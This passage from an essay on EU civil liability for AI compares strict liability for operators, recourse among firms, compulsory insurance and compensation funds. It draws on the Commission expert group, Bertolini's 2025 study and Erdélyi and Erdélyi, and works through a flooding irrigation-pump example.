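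A more detailed version appeared later in 2019 in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, written by the branch of the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies that examined liability as a whole. Its members included Spindler, Bernhard Koch, Ernst Karner and Georg Borges, who wrote the four chapters before Comandé's in his part of the volume, but Comandé was not a member.

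The group would make operators strictly liable for technology that can typically cause significant harm in places where outsiders are exposed to it. For now, this mainly means vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed. In one of the group's examples, a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory leaves the building after its sensors fail and runs into a passer-by. The factory would have to pay even if nobody there was careless. Smart home appliances would usually fall outside the rule, and so might surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place.

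This works well for the passer-by, who only has to prove the injury and that the robot caused it. It would probably not help the neighbour whose field the irrigation pump flooded, because a pump does not move and seldom injures anyone. The neighbour would have to rely on fault or product liability, although the group would reverse the burden of proof where proving fault is disproportionately difficult or expensive.

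A technology can have more than one operator. The owner of a self-driving car decides when and where it drives, but a company may keep updating its maps and software. The group calls the owner a frontend operator and the company a backend operator, and would make whichever has more control over the risk strictly liable. Ideally, the legislature would decide in advance which operator is liable for each technology, since otherwise the victim might have to investigate who had more control before knowing whom to sue.

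The experts disagreed at first about whether owners or producers should bear strict liability. Producers can often prevent accidents at the lowest cost, but owners would end up paying for the producer's insurance through the price of the car. A car maker that is liable for accidents still has a reason to take precautions, because preventing accidents saves it money even if it passes the cost of the remaining ones on to its customers.

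### One responsible operator

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament, proposes strict liability for high-risk AI with a single responsible operator. Its author, Andrea Bertolini, is a specialist in private law at Comandé's school in Pisa.

Parliament had already proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems in October 2020. The proposal would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. But one system could have several operators, all jointly and severally liable, and Bertolini thinks this removed much of the proposal's benefit.

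Bertolini gives the example of a man without arms who drives an adapted car with an AI-controlled prosthesis, leaves the road and dies. The man may have made a mistake, or the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals. Poor maintenance or a fault in the car could also explain the crash. Joint and several liability doesn't help, because nobody can show which parties are liable. He compares the case to a death in a forest where the court cannot tell whether the cause was a gunshot, a wolf or a falling branch.

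Parliament could have avoided this problem by making everyone who qualifies as an operator liable for every accident. Bertolini objects that they would all then buy insurance against the same losses. The waste is probably smaller than it sounds, since the victim would still collect only once and competing insurers would set their premiums accordingly. But the administrative cost of several policies would remain.

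Under Comandé's proposal, the victim would recover all the damage from the last party they were in contact with among those that controlled the AI to provide a product or service. That party could then seek recourse from the other firms. It could avoid liability only for force majeure (roughly, an overwhelming outside event), or possibly if the victim was totally reckless. Comandé would not cap liability, because a €2 million cap may be far too high for a smart home device and far too low for a driverless car crash with several victims.

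Strict liability for a single operator is hard to improve on for victims, because they have one obvious defendant and do not need to prove carelessness, a defect, or which component failed. A layered system can offer them the same only if they are paid first and liability is divided among the layers afterwards, without involving them.

Bertolini's rule is less simple when it comes to deciding which systems it covers and who is liable. He criticises the AI Act's category of high-risk systems because it isn't based on measured risk, so one industrial robot may fall under the strict rule while a very similar one does not. A provider can also document why it considers its system not to be high-risk, which gives the parties another issue to dispute in court. Bertolini therefore wants a procedure to certify the classification in advance. He would also accept making both the provider and the professional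 user liable, perhaps jointly, to match the terms of the AI Act, though the victim might then again have two possible defendants.

In the irrigation pump example, the company that runs the pump would pay the full €300,000, although only the data supplier can install the second set of rain sensors. Comandé's reasoning suggests that compensating the neighbour does not settle who should pay the €10,000 for the sensors to prevent such damage.

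This reply is weaker than it first appears, because a single liable operator has a strong reason to bargain for prevention, provided that it knows about the sensors and can reach the supplier. The operator now bears the whole expected loss of €30,000 a year, so it would be willing to pay the supplier €10,000 to install the sensors. If the four firms shared the loss equally, the other three would split the benefit, and each might wait for another to pay.

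Bertolini also partly answers the worry that firms rarely seek recourse. An operator that has paid many victims for the same flaw can combine its losses in one lawsuit against the manufacturer, or use them in negotiations with a business partner. Individual victims with small claims could not afford such a lawsuit. Combining losses makes recourse more realistic for recurring flaws, though not for a one-off accident such as a flood.

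He finds no evidence that product liability made producers invest more in safety, and credits safety legislation and reputation instead. This is his more fundamental challenge to Comandé's approach, because if liability has so little effect on safety, dividing the damages between firms more exactly will not prevent much harm either.

However, Bertolini also reports that the 1985 directive led to few lawsuits and even fewer successful ones. Producers who rarely have to pay have little reason to change anything, so the directive's record is weak evidence of what a stricter rule would do. Reputation is also unlikely to work on hidden suppliers, since farmers will blame the brand on the pump, not a weather data company they have never heard of. Bertolini and Comandé largely agree on safety legislation, since Comandé treats liability as only one layer. But the lack of evidence is a reason to doubt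 that recourse would account for most of the prevention.

Bertolini wanted to turn the proposed AI Liability Directive into his strict liability rule. Now that the Commission has withdrawn the directive, the EU would need a new proposal to adopt that rule.

### Insurance

Lohsse and colleagues doubt that strict liability for mobile autonomous systems would be viable without insurance, whether voluntary or compulsory, and refer to Borges's chapter on the subject. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so insurance does not replace liability, but makes it much more likely that money is available to pay victims. Insurance can also speed up payment, especially if victims can claim directly from the insurer, which the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies suggests for risks similar to those of road traffic.

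The group would make insurance compulsory only after carefully analysing whether a technology needs it. The case for compulsory insurance is strongest where harm may be frequent or severe and operators are unlikely to be able to pay for it themselves. However, insurers have little experience with new technology and may refuse to cover it. If the law requires a policy that no insurer sells, nobody can legally use the technology. Capping liability would make the risk easier to insure, but it would conflict with Bertolini's wish for unlimited compensation.

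Economists favour compulsory insurance partly because it makes firms bear the costs of their activities. This encourages prevention only if the premium reflects firms' precautions. The pump operator's insurer would have to know that a second set of sensors prevents floods, and which data suppliers have one. It would learn this mostly from the suppliers' records. Accountability duties could therefore make insurance more effective, though this is again an inference from Comandé's position.

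### Compensation funds

A fund can pay even when nobody can identify the firm that caused the harm, or when no firm did anything wrong. Liability rules work worst in these cases. Giusella Finocchiaro, whose 2020 article linked AI liability to accountability, favours sharing the cost collectively. This seems particularly suitable when several products each work as intended but together cause a flood.

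Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that liability generally depends on whether harm was foreseeable, and that some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee. They think courts would stifle innovation if they responded by imposing strict liability on all AI. They prefer guarantee schemes modelled on those that repay depositors when a bank fails. A scheme would pay when the harm was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. Victims who accepted the money would give up their right to sue.

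The AI industry would finance a separate scheme for each sector. Contributions would be compulsory, because otherwise the riskiest firms would be the most eager to join. Firms would pay in advance, and riskier firms would pay more.

According to Erdélyi and Erdélyi, funds are generally faster and cheaper than courts once they exist, but setting one up can be a massive administrative burden. Funds are also less transparent than trials, which matters to victims who want a public account of what happened. A fund for AI accidents would still have to determine whether AI was involved. In the case of the driver with the prosthesis, it would have to decide whether to pay for what may have been an ordinary driving mistake.

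The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies sees a smaller role for funds. It considers new general funds unnecessary if the liability rules work properly. Where insurance is compulsory, it says a fund should cover harm from uninsured or unidentified technology, as existing funds do for road accidents. The group also suggests that people seriously injured by hackers could receive the same compensation as victims of violent crime.

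Funds are weakest at prevention. Erdélyi and Erdélyi concede that no-fault insurance schemes, which pay accident victims without a lawsuit, promote carelessness. Suppose a fund covers 100 irrigation systems like the one in the example, each with four different firms, and all 400 firms contribute equally. Expected losses are €3 million a year, so each firm pays €7,500. If one data supplier spends €10,000 on extra sensors, expected losses fall by €30,000, but the supplier has almost no incentive to buy them because its own contribution falls by only €75.

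Risk-based contributions could restore the incentive, but only if the fund charged a supplier without the sensors at least €10,000 a year more than a supplier with them. To justify the difference, the fund would need to know that the sensors prevent floods and that no other firm could do so more cheaply. A court dividing the loss in recourse needs much the same information. But the fund can establish the facts once for all suppliers, while courts may have to do so in every lawsuit.

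A fund could also seek recourse after paying the victim. Erdélyi and Erdélyi report that critics of no-fault insurance see little practical difference from litigation once insurers can do this, because somebody still has to investigate the cause. The delay need not affect the victim if the fund pays first and sues later, but the additional cost is harder to avoid.

### Combining the proposals

A party can be strictly liable to the victim and still use accountability records to recover the money from others, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies comes close to recommending this combination. It says producers should equip their technology to record its operation where this is technically feasible and proportionate. If the log is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the victim needed the log to prove. An operator that pays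 because of this presumption could recover the money from a producer that failed to provide logging.

If the legislature extended strict liability to pumps, the company that runs the pump in the example, or its insurer, would compensate the neighbour first. If the log pointed to a wrong rain forecast, the insurer could ask the data supplier what it had done to check its forecasts. If the maker had built the pump without a log, it might have to bear the loss. Even a complete log would not show what each precaution would have cost, so the court would still need evidence from the firms.

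Sometimes the records will not show what each firm contributed. The group has a rule for companies that cooperate to supply parts of one product, such as a smart alarm, the hub it connects to and the platform that runs them. If a burglary succeeds because one of these failed, but nobody can tell which, the companies would be jointly liable to the homeowner. They would also be jointly liable, for their combined share, to any outside firm seeking recourse. The group fears that companies would otherwise split their products into components to obscure responsibility. It expects them to agree in advance how to share the cost. The division would then depend on contracts, whereas Comandé wants the law to set it.

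The loss can also be divided according to the probability that each activity caused it. The Principles of European Tort Law, drafted by the group of scholars to which Comandé belongs, do this when several activities could each have caused the damage and nobody knows which one did. The expert group considers this fairer overall, but it disadvantages victims in the same way as the proportional liability that Custers and colleagues propose. Using probabilities only in recourse, after the victim has been paid, would avoid this problem.

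Any such combination costs more to run than a system that holds a single operator liable without recourse. For a loss of a few hundred euros, finding out which firm could have prevented it would cost more than the insurer could recover. Recourse therefore makes sense mainly for large losses and recurring flaws. In other cases, premiums and safety rules would have to encourage prevention.

Lohsse and colleagues also recommended a combination, and wanted it to differ by sector. A general rule of strict liability would adapt more easily to new risks, but it might also cover every use of AI in a smartphone. Rules for particular sectors are more predictable, though they tend to lag behind the technology. For delivery robots, legislators can start from the rules for cars. Irrigation pumps have no obvious model, and legislators would first have to decide whether flooded crops justify strict liability.
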